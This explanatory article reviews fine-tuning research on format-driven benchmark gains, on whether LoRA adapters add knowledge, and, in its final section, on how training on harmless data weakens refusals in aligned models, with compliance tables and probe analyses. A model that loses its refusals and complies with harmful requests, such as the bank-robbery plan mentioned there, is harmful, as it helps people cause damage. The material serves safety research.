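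Sometimes the model really hasn't answered. In another pilot, with a different system message and a shorter length limit, the format share for one Qwen pair on MMLU was only 31%, against 86% and 88% in the main study. The fixed extractor's figures show why:

| Model | Answers it could read | Correct among those | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 54.8% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Trained | 75.8% | 56.7% | 43.0% |

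The fixed-extractor gain is 12.4 points, but the two models were about equally accurate when they gave a readable answer, so most of the gain came from stating an answer more often. This part of the gain is not included in the format share, but it isn't new knowledge either. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reinforcement learning: on problems outside the training set, the gain came from finishing answers, while reliability stayed flat. A useful report therefore gives three numbers for each model: how often it states an answer, how often those answers are right, and its overall accuracy.

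The choice of the ordinary extractor matters at least as much. These are the gains that different extractors found in the same ARC-Challenge outputs:

| Extractor | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| simple-evals, which needs an "Answer:" line | −1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, box and then text | +1.0 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| MATH and Open-Reasoner-Zero, box only | +30.6 |

Across all pairs, benchmarks and prompts, the largest and smallest gains measured with ordinary extractors differed by a median of 15 points. Some of that spread comes from the simple-evals extractor, which looks for an "Answer:" line that neither prompt requested. Without that extractor, the median was about 10 points. The share of the gain due to format also varied by extractor: it was about 85% for the two box-only extractors on their own comparisons and 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's.

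The share of a gain that comes from format depends on the two models, the prompt and the two extractors, so a developer can't use Lyu's 82% to discount someone else's score. Lyu recommends naming the extractor, reporting how often it finds an answer in the original model's output, and scoring the stored outputs again with a second extractor. Developers can instead avoid extraction. The default MMLU test in EleutherAI's evaluation harness compares the probabilities that the model gives to the four options. This removes extraction errors, but it doesn't test the written answer that a user would receive.

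### Changing the training instead of the scoring

Some tasks have no single letter to extract. *How2Everything* scores written instructions with a language model judge that checks whether any error or omission would stop the reader from reaching the goal. The paper tests for format effects by varying the training.

In their first test, they took checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B and gave each one the same supervised fine-tuning, followed by reinforcement learning. They argue that if the training taught only format, an early, weaker checkpoint should gain about as much as a later, stronger one. Supervised fine-tuning fit that pattern, adding between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint, but the gain from reinforcement learning grew from 3.6 points at 10% of pretraining to 20.3 at the end.

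This makes a pure format effect less likely but doesn't rule it out. A weak model gives fewer answers that are good apart from their format, so the gain from fixing format could also grow with pretraining. A direct count of format errors is more convincing. By the end of pretraining, only 3.4% of the model's procedures had the wrong number of steps, so correcting that error could not produce a 20-point gain.

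The second test restricted the topics used in reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B:

| Training topics | Gain, all topics | Gain, science | Gain, food |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 14 | +10.1 | +6.9 | +9.9 |
| Science, mathematics and technology only | +9.4 | +8.4 | +7.5 |
| Food and dining only | +5.6 | +1.9 | +8.1 |

If fine-tuning taught only format, training on food and training on science should transfer equally well. Training on food transferred poorly to science, which suggests that content mattered. But training on science helped almost everywhere, with its largest gain, 14.9 points, on crime and law. The model could have learned the format or a general skill such as not leaving out steps, and the test can't separate the two.

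Neither test rules out an effect of answer length, which *How2Everything* had to control for separately. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 38.5 to 48.6 when training included a reward for staying near the reference length. In a preliminary run without that reward, the score reached 67.0, but the answers were about one and a half times as long as the references.

A third kind of check keeps the format of the training data but removes the content. *WOVEN* (2026), which trains models to predict how an action changes a scene in an image, compared training on its real data with the same amount of training on control sets in the same four-option question format. Only the real data produced gains on other tasks, so practice with the format alone cannot explain them.

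*Continuous Learning from Executable Environments* (2026) used a control that broke the link between requests and the actions that answered them, and describes this control as "destructive, not neutral". A model trained on mismatched pairs may learn to ignore requests, and so lose whatever it would have gained from seeing the format. If the gain disappears under this control, that shows correct pairs are necessary for it, but the format may still have contributed.

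### Is following a format a skill?

One objection to calling part of a gain "only format" is that people want models that answer in the form they ask for. Samanta and colleagues make this point about their own results. Software that reads a model's output may look for the answer only in the box, and a correct answer elsewhere is then useless.

The objection is right about some of the gain. When Lyu's prompt asked for a boxed answer, 45% of the base models' readable answers and 70% of the trained models' had the box. This increase is an improvement in instruction-following, and the strict score matters to a developer whose software reads only the box.

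Scoring higher by answering in the requested format is different from knowing more science, and there may be easier ways to get the same gain, such as a better answer extractor or an example in the prompt. The gain may not even come from better instruction-following. When a prompt asks for a boxed answer, a model that has learned to box every answer and a model that follows the request will both score well. Asking both for an "Answer:" line instead would tell them apart.

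## Does an adapter add knowledge, or only a new way of answering?

If a change of format can account for much of a higher score, LoRA training may not add any new knowledge to a model. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues, 2024) argues that LoRA adds none when used for instruction tuning, which trains a model on general requests paired with helpful answers. According to the paper, the adapter learns how to begin sentences and which style to use, and the rest of each answer comes from what the model learned in pretraining. If that were true of all LoRA training, a company that trained an adapter on its returns policy would get a model that sounded like its staff but knew no more about returns than before.

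Later experiments show that even small adapters can store new facts. But much of what adapters learn in ordinary use seems to be a new way of answering, and facts that a model has stored can be hard to retrieve.

### Comparing two models token by token

Ghosh and colleagues trained base models, mainly from Meta's LLaMA-2 family, with either LoRA or full fine-tuning. They then measured how far each tuned model had moved from its base model:

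1. The tuned model answers a request, always writing its most probable next token.
2. At every position, the base model receives the same request and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and computes its own probabilities for the next token.
3. The researchers compare the two models' probabilities at that position.

One of their measures is KL divergence. If the tuned model gives a token the probability p and the base model gives it q, the usual form is

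KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where the sum covers every possible next token. It is zero when the models agree completely and grows as they diverge. Another measure is the *base rank*, the place of the tuned model's chosen token in the base model's list of most probable tokens. A base rank of 1 means that the base model would have written the same token. Ghosh and colleagues count a token as shifted if it isn't among the base model's top three.

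Suppose the tuned model writes "Thanks for getting in touch." The base model might rank "Thanks" fiftieth as the first word of an answer, but it will almost certainly rank "touch" first after "Thanks for getting in", so only the opening counts as shifted.

The LoRA models' divergence from the base model was high in the first 5% of each sentence's tokens (one token in a twenty-token sentence) and dropped sharply in the remaining 95%. Full fine-tuning shifted token probabilities much more, and more evenly across the sentence.

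Ghosh and colleagues found that training LoRA adapters on more data made little difference to the quality of their answers. They compared adapters trained on about 1,000, 52,000 and 326,000 examples, using GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. None of the five scores changed significantly, and the same was true in medicine. An adapter trained on 1,000 examples also gave more factual and useful answers than a model fully fine-tuned on 326,000, so the larger shift under full fine-tuning didn't mean better knowledge.

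Learning a new style can make a model less accurate. Some models trained on long, detailed answers began their own answers correctly and then invented details, apparently because they were imitating the length of the training answers. Models trained on simplified versions of the same answers did this less.

### What the comparison can miss

Averaging over tokens is a poor way to look for facts, because a fact can occupy a single token. An adapter that has learned a returns policy might answer, "You can return your kettle within 45 days of delivery, as long as you still have the receipt." The base model could predict nearly every word of this except "45". An adapter could learn a thousand such facts and still have a low average divergence from the base model. The few shifted tokens would mostly fall in the later 95% of each sentence, among many words the base model could already predict.

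The comparison can also hide a reversal of meaning. If an adapter changes the model's answer from "Yes" to "No", the base model, given that "No", may predict every word of the explanation that follows. The comparison then shows only one shifted token, even though the answer now means the opposite.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, may explain part of the contrast with full fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues used the same rate for both methods. Schulman later tuned the rate separately for each method on 14 models and found that the best rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. The shared rate therefore probably changed the adapters too little or the fully tuned models too much.

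Ghosh and colleagues limit their claim to instruction data. They warn against extending it to fine-tuning in general, which may need other kinds of data to improve a model's knowledge. Their main experiments used rank 8, although ranks from 2 to 32 performed similarly. They also started from base models, whereas developers usually start from an aligned model.

The choice of data also affects how much knowledge an adapter can add. Another language model wrote the answers in Alpaca, one of the main datasets, and a base model's pretraining data probably already covered most of their content. If so, training on them can't add much knowledge.

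### How much an adapter can hold

Schulman tested LoRA on similar data, including Tulu 3, a successor to the largest dataset that Ghosh and colleagues used. The adapters had ranks from 1 to 512, and each was trained for one pass over the data. The prediction error of high-rank adapters fell at the same rate as under full fine-tuning and was still falling late in training. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Schulman's explanation is that they ran out of capacity. The error is measured over every token, so some of the improvement could still be style, but it's hard to see how learning to begin sentences could use up an adapter's capacity.

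Schulman concludes that LoRA can match full fine-tuning if the adapter covers all layers and has enough trained weights to store the information to be learned. Covering the feed-forward (MLP) layers, which process each position separately and hold most of the model's weights, is especially important. Schulman suggests about 1 bit per token of training text as a rough upper limit on the information to be learned. A thousand customer-service replies of 100 tokens each would then contain at most about 100,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B already has 3 million weights, so the adapter is unlikely to be too small for such a dataset.

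In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) found that language models can store 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured the capacity of adapters in bits per weight by training them to memorise sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 is 2¹¹, each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704 bits.

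A model that gives a sequence the probability P can encode it in −log₂ P bits. Nothing about one random sequence helps to predict another, so if the tuned model needs only 300 bits for a sequence, the adapter must have stored the other 404. On a small model with 2.2 million weights, the results were:

| What the researchers trained | Bits stored per trained weight |
|---|---|
| All of the model's weights | 3.95 |
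| LoRA on all layers, rank 16 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP layers only, rank 5 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all layers, rank 1 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention layers only, rank 8 | 2.03 |
| Soft prompt of 190 vectors | 0.19 |

The MLP-only and attention-only adapters had nearly the same number of trained weights, so placement made a large difference. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the gap was more than fourfold.

Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on all linear layers of a 7-billion-weight model has about 40 million trained weights and can store about 10 megabytes of incompressible data. They extrapolated this from smaller models, the largest of which had 1.5 billion weights. An adapter on a randomly initialised network stored at least as much when training could also adjust the scale of the network's outputs, so this capacity didn't come from pretraining.

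Memorising random tokens is an unusual task, so Tan and colleagues also planted secrets in ordinary training data. They trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an aligned model, to read fields from personnel records. A few extra examples paired a question whose answer was in no record, such as what the code of "user80400" was, with a secret answer, in this case "49". After supervised training, the adapter had stored 92% of the information in the two-digit codes and 60% of the information in eight-digit identifiers. It stored 4.5 of an identifier's 26.4 bits when the identifier appeared once in the dataset, and 23.8 bits when it appeared 16 times.

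These secrets are direct evidence against the strong claim. The codes were random, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining, and the adapter had only half the rank that Ghosh and colleagues used.

Reinforcement learning on the same data stored none of the secrets, because it rewards only answers the model generates itself, and the model almost never guessed a code correctly. An adapter trained this way is much closer to what Ghosh and colleagues described, a change in how the model answers rather than in what it knows.

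### From a tone of voice to facts

Learning a subject takes much more than storing a few codes. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) used LoRA to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on an easy task and a hard one. For the easy task, they trained models to write in ten tones, such as formal, sarcastic and melancholic, and another model matched 96.3% of the answers to the right tone. For the hard task, they trained Gemini on 259 Wikipedia articles about events after its original training data ended. It then answered only 11% of questions about those events correctly.

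The two cases differ in more than style and knowledge, so they support Ghosh and colleagues less strongly than they seem to. A tone carries only about 5 bits of information by Zhao and colleagues' estimate, whereas the articles contain hundreds of facts. The tone test also used the same kind of conversation as the training, while the Wikipedia test used questions about material that the model had seen only as articles.

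Zhao and colleagues varied these differences one at a time in nearly 4,000 experiments on two Gemini models. Some of the facts were about invented people and species, such as how many Australian parliamentarians a fictional diplomat had met, so the models couldn't have learned them in pretraining.

The form of the training data mattered a great deal. Question-and-answer pairs worked best for nearly every test except multi-step reasoning. They even beat Wikipedia-style articles when the test was to fill a gap in such an article. Models found numbers harder to learn than other facts. Accuracy dropped steadily as the number of facts rose from 20 to 4,000, even though the training data grew in proportion. It made little difference whether a fact concerned the real world, an invented person or the model's own assigned persona.

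An adapter can learn facts, at least in modest numbers and from suitable data. But even models that answered direct questions correctly often failed to use the same facts in multi-step reasoning. Earlier work that Zhao and colleagues cite also found that training on new facts may make models more likely to invent answers.

### Storing a fact and retrieving it

A model that fails a question about its training data may not have stored the fact, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it from that question. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) used invented countries and capitals to separate these two cases in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*. Their main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small base model, without LoRA, but they report the same contrast with LoRA.

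In the first stage of training, one model was trained on 1,000 capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B."). Another was trained on the same capitals in five forms, including questions, dialogue and instructions. In the second stage, both models received identical training on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

Jang and colleagues compared a model trained only on statements with one trained on five forms. Both could complete "The capital of X is" for over 99% of the new countries tested. On "- Capital of X:", a list form that neither had seen in training, the statement-only model got 0.0% right and the five-form model got 97.7%. Making the second stage four times as long didn't help the statement-only model.

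The missing facts were already in the weights. Jang and colleagues copied the hidden state just before the answer from a successful prompt to the same point in a failing one. This raised accuracy on the list form from 0.0% to 96.3% without further training. Rewriting the list prompt to end with "is" worked almost as well. Like the end-of-prompt evidence on refusals, this suggests that the last few tokens before an answer strongly influence what the model does.

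The first stage didn't need correct facts. Jang and colleagues paired each country with another country's capital and used a different request form. Average accuracy on two unseen forms later reached 68%, compared with 1% after training on statements alone. Training on currencies instead of capitals raised it to 94%. But some unusual wordings remained difficult. The model trained on five forms completed "X's capital is" correctly only 16.5% of the time.

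These results make it hard to separate knowledge from a way of answering. Training on question forms adds no facts about new countries, but it can determine whether the model answers questions about them. An adapter that learned only how to begin an answer could therefore improve factual accuracy by helping the model reach facts it already stores. The gap between statements and other forms may also explain part of Gemini's 11%, since that model was trained on articles and then tested with questions.

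### Measuring how much training teaches

Accuracy can't tell a model that has learned a subject from one that has learned to show what it knew. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the information that training adds. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), uses the model's loss on each target answer, which is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to it. A probability of 1/4 is a loss of 2 bits, and 1/2 is a loss of 1 bit. The formula is

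EDL = Σ ℓᵢ − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model first trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples of the same kind. If the training answers were surprising at first and similar answers no longer are, the model has learned something that carries over to new examples.

Suppose an adapter trains on eight multiple-choice questions with four options each, and every target answer has the form "The answer is C." Consider only the letter to begin with. A model that is guessing gives the right letter a probability of 1/4, so it loses 2 bits per question. It guesses on the first five questions, then picks up a rule that raises the probability to 1/2 for the last three and for new questions:

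EDL = (5 × 2 + 3 × 1) − 8 × 1 = 5 bits

If the letters had been random, there would have been no rule to find, so the loss would have stayed at 2 bits and the EDL would be 8 × 2 − 8 × 2 = 0. With more passes over the data, the model could memorise all eight letters, but this wouldn't raise the EDL. The formula uses only the loss on each example before the model first trains on it and the loss on new examples, and memorising random letters improves neither. If memorising made the model confidently wrong on new questions, the EDL would be negative.

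Learning the words "The answer is" also reduces the loss. Suppose these words cost 6 bits in the first answer, 2 bits in the second and nothing after that. If training stopped after two, four, five or eight questions, the EDL in bits would be:

| Questions | "The answer is" | Letter | Total | Total per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 2.6 |
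| 8 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 1.6 |

The format causes an early spike that fades as further examples add nothing to it. Donoway and colleagues call such an effect a transient. The rule about letters appears only later, as a rise from 2.0 to 2.6 bits per question. After two questions, the total would be 8 bits of learning, even though the model was no better at choosing a letter.

Random answer letters wouldn't remove those 8 bits, because "The answer is" is equally predictable whichever letter follows. With random labels, the total is near zero only if the format tokens are excluded. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens or normalising the output. If the whole answer is a single letter, one token carries both format and content, so a researcher could instead compare the probabilities of the four options with each other.

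EDL does not capture memorised isolated facts. One user's secret code does not help predict another's, so if Tan and colleagues had tested their adapter on the codes of new users, its EDL for the codes themselves would have been about zero, however many codes it had memorised. EDL is suited to measuring skills and general rules. It also depends on the training method, and it does not show how the model makes its better predictions.

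### Elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues designed EDL to distinguish *elicitation*, which brings out an ability the model already had, from *teaching*, which gives it one it lacked. A model can do equally badly on a test before either kind of improvement.

In elicitation, the first few examples show the model which of its abilities to use and later ones add little, so EDL per example falls from the start. In teaching, EDL per example can rise at first, because the model may need to see several parts of a skill before any of them helps on new examples. Learning a format produces the same early fall as elicitation, which is another reason to exclude format tokens from the score.

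*Bits That Count* (2026), the companion study, tested these predictions on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. It found that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to reach much of the model's maximum performance.

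Donoway and colleagues also report that shuffling the labels brought the EDL close to zero, as it should. In another test, they first taught a model a related skill, such as multiplication in a different notation. Training on the target task then looked like elicitation instead of teaching, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed what the model knew and the pattern changed with it.

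Donoway and colleagues also predict when LoRA will do worse than full fine-tuning. Adapters fell behind at roughly 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per weight in teaching. They link the lower figure to how little information elicitation requires, but have no theory that explains the exact values. The teaching figure is of the same order as the 2 to 3.4 bits per weight that Tan and colleagues measured for memorising random tokens, although the two studies measure different things.

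Fine-tuning can elicit abilities a model already has by training very few weights. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) compared training small, randomly chosen sets of weights with full fine-tuning. Training 10 to 100 weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it.

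At 32 bits each, 100 weights hold at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. That is too little to teach the model a new subject, so most of the recovered performance must come from what the model could already do. Training either brought out a hidden ability or taught the model to answer in the expected form. Both need few bits, so we can't tell from the size of the update which one happened.

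Results from larger adapters are often ambiguous in the same way. In *How Much is Too Much?*, Rathore, Kumar and colleagues (2025) trained adapters of rank 8 to 128 on two aligned models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy on MMLU rose from 37% to about 57% at every rank, compared with 53% under full fine-tuning. They counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, so part of the gain probably came from better formatting. Training on medical questions also raised the same model's accuracy on legal questions from 34% to 58%. Rathore and colleagues take this as a sign of transferable skills, but practice at giving answers in the right form is a simpler explanation, since both tests are multiple-choice and medical training is unlikely to teach much law.

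Fine-tuning brings out some of a model's existing abilities more easily than others. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained random fractions of a LoRA adapter's weights on examples of a chosen behaviour. Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and training 5% of the adapter's weights was enough to bring this out about as strongly as training all of them. Getting the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to refer to birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%.

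Gemma could presumably write Greek before this training, so a change that adds no knowledge can still need a fairly large update if the model has no tendency towards it. The behaviours that emerge most readily are those the model already shows in some contexts. Unwanted behaviour may be among them, so a small adapter isn't necessarily safe.

### How far the strong claim survives

A LoRA adapter can add knowledge as well as change how a model answers. A rank-4 adapter memorised random codes, and adapters taught Gemini facts about made-up people. But when the training data are general requests with helpful answers, an adapter seems mostly to change how the model uses what it already knows, and more data of the same kind may do little to make its answers more accurate.

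The content and form of the training data probably matter more than the choice of LoRA. If a company wants its adapter to learn a returns policy, it should write question-and-answer pairs that repeat each rule in several wordings. If it trains the adapter on a thousand polite replies that mention the policy's 45-day limit only once, the adapter will probably learn the tone but not the limit.

The company can test whether the adapter added knowledge by leaving a few rules out of the training data. It can then ask the aligned and tuned models about both the trained and the omitted rules, in wordings the training didn't use. If accuracy rises equally on both sets of rules, the adapter has probably learned a way of answering. If it rises only on the trained rules, the adapter has stored them and the model can retrieve them.

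## Why do refusals weaken after training on harmless data?

An adapter that changes how a model starts its answers can also change whether it refuses, because a refusal usually begins with a stock opening such as "I can't help with that." A dataset of customer-service replies has few such openings, so training on it can weaken refusals even though it contains no dangerous requests. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) was the first paper to report that refusals often weaken after training on harmless data.

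They trained two aligned models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public sets of everyday requests with helpful answers. For Llama-2-7b-Chat they used full fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5 Turbo they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where they could choose only the number of passes over the data. After one pass, each model answered 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of answers with a rating of 5 rose in every case:

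| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Refusals weakened unevenly across subjects. Both models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than others, perhaps because the original safety training covered those subjects less well.

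Qi and colleagues suggested two possible causes but didn't test them. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might work against its earlier training to be harmless. A refusal rate can't distinguish these explanations, because it would fall in both cases.

### Which data weaken refusals?

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) provide the fullest evidence in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight aligned chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. They trained 120 of these with LoRA, one for each combination of the eight models, five harmless datasets and three random seeds. (The seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples.) The other 18 were full fine-tunes of two of the models on three of the datasets.

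The adapters had rank 16 and covered only the attention layers. Each was trained for 200 steps with a batch size of eight, or 1,600 examples in total, which is small by the standards of commercial fine-tuning.

The instruction-style datasets were Alpaca, Dolly and Code-Alpaca, which contains programming requests. The task-style datasets were GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, and MedQA, which contains medical exam questions.

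Each model then answered 288 harmful requests. One language model labelled every answer as a refusal, a deflection (such as a lecture or a safe alternative), compliance or incoherent text, and a second model from another developer repeated the labelling. The two labelling models agreed on whether an answer complied in 98.7% of cases for the seven main models and their adapters, and in 93.3% for the full fine-tunes, whose answers were less fluent. No person checked the labels, so mistakes made by both labelling models could have gone unnoticed.

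The table gives harmful compliance with LoRA, as the range over the three seeds:

| Model | Aligned | Alpaca | Dolly | Code-Alpaca | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1% | 34–59% | 34–58% | 36–43% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3% | 25–26% | 25–32% | 23–34% | 3–4% | 1–4% |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 64–68% | 46–52% | 77–92% | 22–25% | 23–28% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7% | 18–24% | 10–18% | 14–15% | 5–6% | 2–4% |
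| OLMo-2-13B | 1% | 19–29% | 29–48% | 7–12% | 24–36% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1% | 16–24% | 11–19% | 10–36% | 1–2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 13–22% | 16–22% | 14–17% | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 17–22% | 11–17% | 18–20% | 1–2% | 0–3% |

Cao and colleagues count a model's refusals as weakened if its harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. Training on Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA runs, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15, with median rises in harmful compliance of 22, 22 and 15 points. These figures exclude Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its weights for each token. Task-style data mostly changed compliance by only a few points, but GSM8K raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B, much more than Code-Alpaca did there.

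The random seed also affected how much refusals weakened. Three adapters for Qwen3-14B, trained on Code-Alpaca with otherwise identical settings, complied with 10%, 13% and 36% of the harmful requests. That 26-point gap was the largest for any LoRA setting, and the median was 5 points. A developer who trains one adapter and finds its refusals intact therefore can't assume the next run will keep them too.

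Full fine-tuning weakened refusals more than LoRA did. After instruction-style training, harmful compliance in Llama-3.1-8B was 54–84% with full fine-tuning and 34–59% with LoRA. In Qwen3-8B, it was 41–71% with full fine-tuning and 23–34% with LoRA. The learning rate for LoRA was ten times that for full fine-tuning, close to the ratio Schulman found best, so the comparison is fairer than one with a shared rate. But full fine-tuning also changed layers that had no adapters, so the difference may reflect where the adapters were placed as much as their low rank.

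It is still uncertain why instruction-style data do more harm. Earlier studies that Cao and colleagues review have linked the damage to training examples that resemble harmful ones, to unusual examples, and to how similar the new data are to the original safety data.

The rank-one illustration suggests that the variety of the training data may also matter. Alpaca covers many subjects, and nearly every request in it gets immediate help, so the update that fits the data best may be one that applies to any request. The problems in GSM8K are more alike, so an adapter could learn a change that depends on the prompt being a mathematics problem. However, an adapter trained only on mathematics still weakened refusals in OLMo-2-13B, which is a reason not to rely on this explanation.

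### What changes inside the model?

The aligned Llama-3.1-8B refuses when asked for instructions on robbing a bank. After 200 training steps on Alpaca, it starts writing a plan, but after the same training on GSM8K, it still refuses. Nothing in Alpaca teaches that robbing banks is acceptable, so either the model's hidden states no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or they still do and the model complies anyway.

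Cao and colleagues used a *frozen probe* to find out which had happened. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's hidden states. Theirs worked as follows:

1. The aligned model reads 432 harmful and 432 harmless requests. The researchers record its hidden states in two places: at the last token of the request itself, and at the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins.
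2. For each layer and each place, they fit a linear probe. It turns a hidden state h into a score, w·h + b, that is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones.
3. They freeze the probe's weights, w and b.
4. The fine-tuned model reads 576 new requests, half of them harmful, and the old probe scores its hidden states.

A frozen probe is a stricter test because it works only if the information is still represented as it was in the aligned model. A new probe fitted to the tuned model could succeed even if that representation had changed.

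To measure how well the probe separates the two kinds of request, they divide the gap between the average scores by the spread of scores within each kind:

d′ = (average score, harmful − average score, harmless) / spread

*Retention* is the tuned model's d′ divided by the aligned model's. Suppose that in the aligned model, harmful requests score 1 on average, harmless ones score 0, and the spread is 0.1, so d′ is 10. If training lowers the harmful average to 0.53 and increases the spread to 0.13, d′ falls to 0.53 / 0.13 = 4.1, and retention is 0.41. These changes are realistic. At the template's last token, where refusals weakened, the gap between the harmful and harmless averages shrank to a median 0.53 of its original size, and the spread grew by a factor of 1.30.

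The median retention over all the fine-tuned models was:

| Place | Refusals weakened (84 models) | Refusals kept (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

At the end of the request, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests as well as before in every model, including the Ministral adapter that complied with 92% of harmful requests. It scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time.

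The change appeared a few tokens later, at the end of the template. There, the model's representations of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which had not moved. With the cut-off that suited the aligned model, the probe missed a median 39% of harmful requests at this point, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request. It still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones at least 98.1% of the time, so the distinction had shrunk but not disappeared.

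For example, on a scale where 0 is the aligned model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the bank-robbery request drifted from 1.02 to 0.52 after training on Alpaca, but only to 1.01 after training on GSM8K.

### How closely the drift follows refusals

Within each of the eight models, every version with weakened refusals had lower retention at the template's last token than every version that kept them. Across all 138 versions, those with larger rises in harmful compliance tended to have lower retention (rank correlation −0.87, where −1 would mean they always did). This trend is better evidence than the split at 10 points, because the margin between the two groups was small in three models.

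Individual requests followed the same pattern. On the scale from 0 to 1, the harmful requests a tuned model complied with had a median position of 0.39 at the end of the template, compared with 0.62 for those it refused. At the end of the request itself, the requests it complied with were still at 0.95. The aligned model's scores poorly predicted which requests would later succeed, so the successful ones weren't mainly borderline cases from the start.

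A low score doesn't always lead to compliance. After Alpaca training, the score for one request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but Llama still declined it, with a warning instead of its stock refusal.

Retention also can't be used to predict compliance across models. Qwen3-32B kept 0.57 to 0.76 of its separation, and its compliance rose by 11 to 20 points. Five versions of Gemma-3-12B kept less, 0.42 to 0.50, but their compliance rose by at most 8 points.

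The drift starts early, like the change in format. Cao and colleagues tested one seed of each LoRA run at several points during training. In the runs that ended with weakened refusals, median retention fell to 0.50 after 25 steps (200 examples) and finished at 0.45. The median rise in harmful compliance was 9 points at step 25 and 22 points at the end of training.

In a separate test on a reasoning model, the change in refusals was hard to distinguish from the change in format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally reasons before it answers, and before training it finished its reasoning on 249 of 288 harmful requests. After LoRA training on instruction-style data, it almost stopped reasoning. Cao and colleagues left this model out of their main results because its compliance was measured on different kinds of text before and after training.

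### What a probe can show about cause

At least for these models and requests, the frozen probe rules out the explanation that the models started complying because their hidden states no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

That doesn't mean the safety training survived. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fitted similar probes to three base models with no safety training. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for aligned models built on those base models, so most of the distinction comes from pretraining. Safety training may mainly link that distinction to refusal, and the model could lose the link while keeping the distinction.

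Forgetting therefore remains a possible explanation in a narrower sense, since the model may forget how to respond to harmful requests but still be able to identify them. The results also fit a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. A strong enough push towards starting a helpful answer could override the link between identifying a harmful request and refusing it, without erasing that link.

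The probe also can't show that the drift at the end of the template causes the extra compliance, since a model may contain information it doesn't use. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either place.

Another reason to be careful about the correlation is that the score at the end of the template may measure little more than the model's inclination to refuse. Cao and colleagues tested the aligned models on harmless requests written to look harmful, which such models tend to refuse. The probe at the end of the template classed 47–83% of these requests as harmful, while the probe at the end of the request classed only 1–6% as harmful. If the template score measures the inclination to refuse, it's unsurprising that it falls when refusals become rarer.

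Fine-tuning also changes the model's activations at the end of the template in ways unrelated to harm. The median retention there of a frozen control probe, which detected whether a request was long or short, fell to 0.72 where refusals survived and to 0.58 where they weakened. The harm probe followed refusals much more closely than the length probe did, but part of the change would probably happen under any training that teaches a model to start its answers differently.

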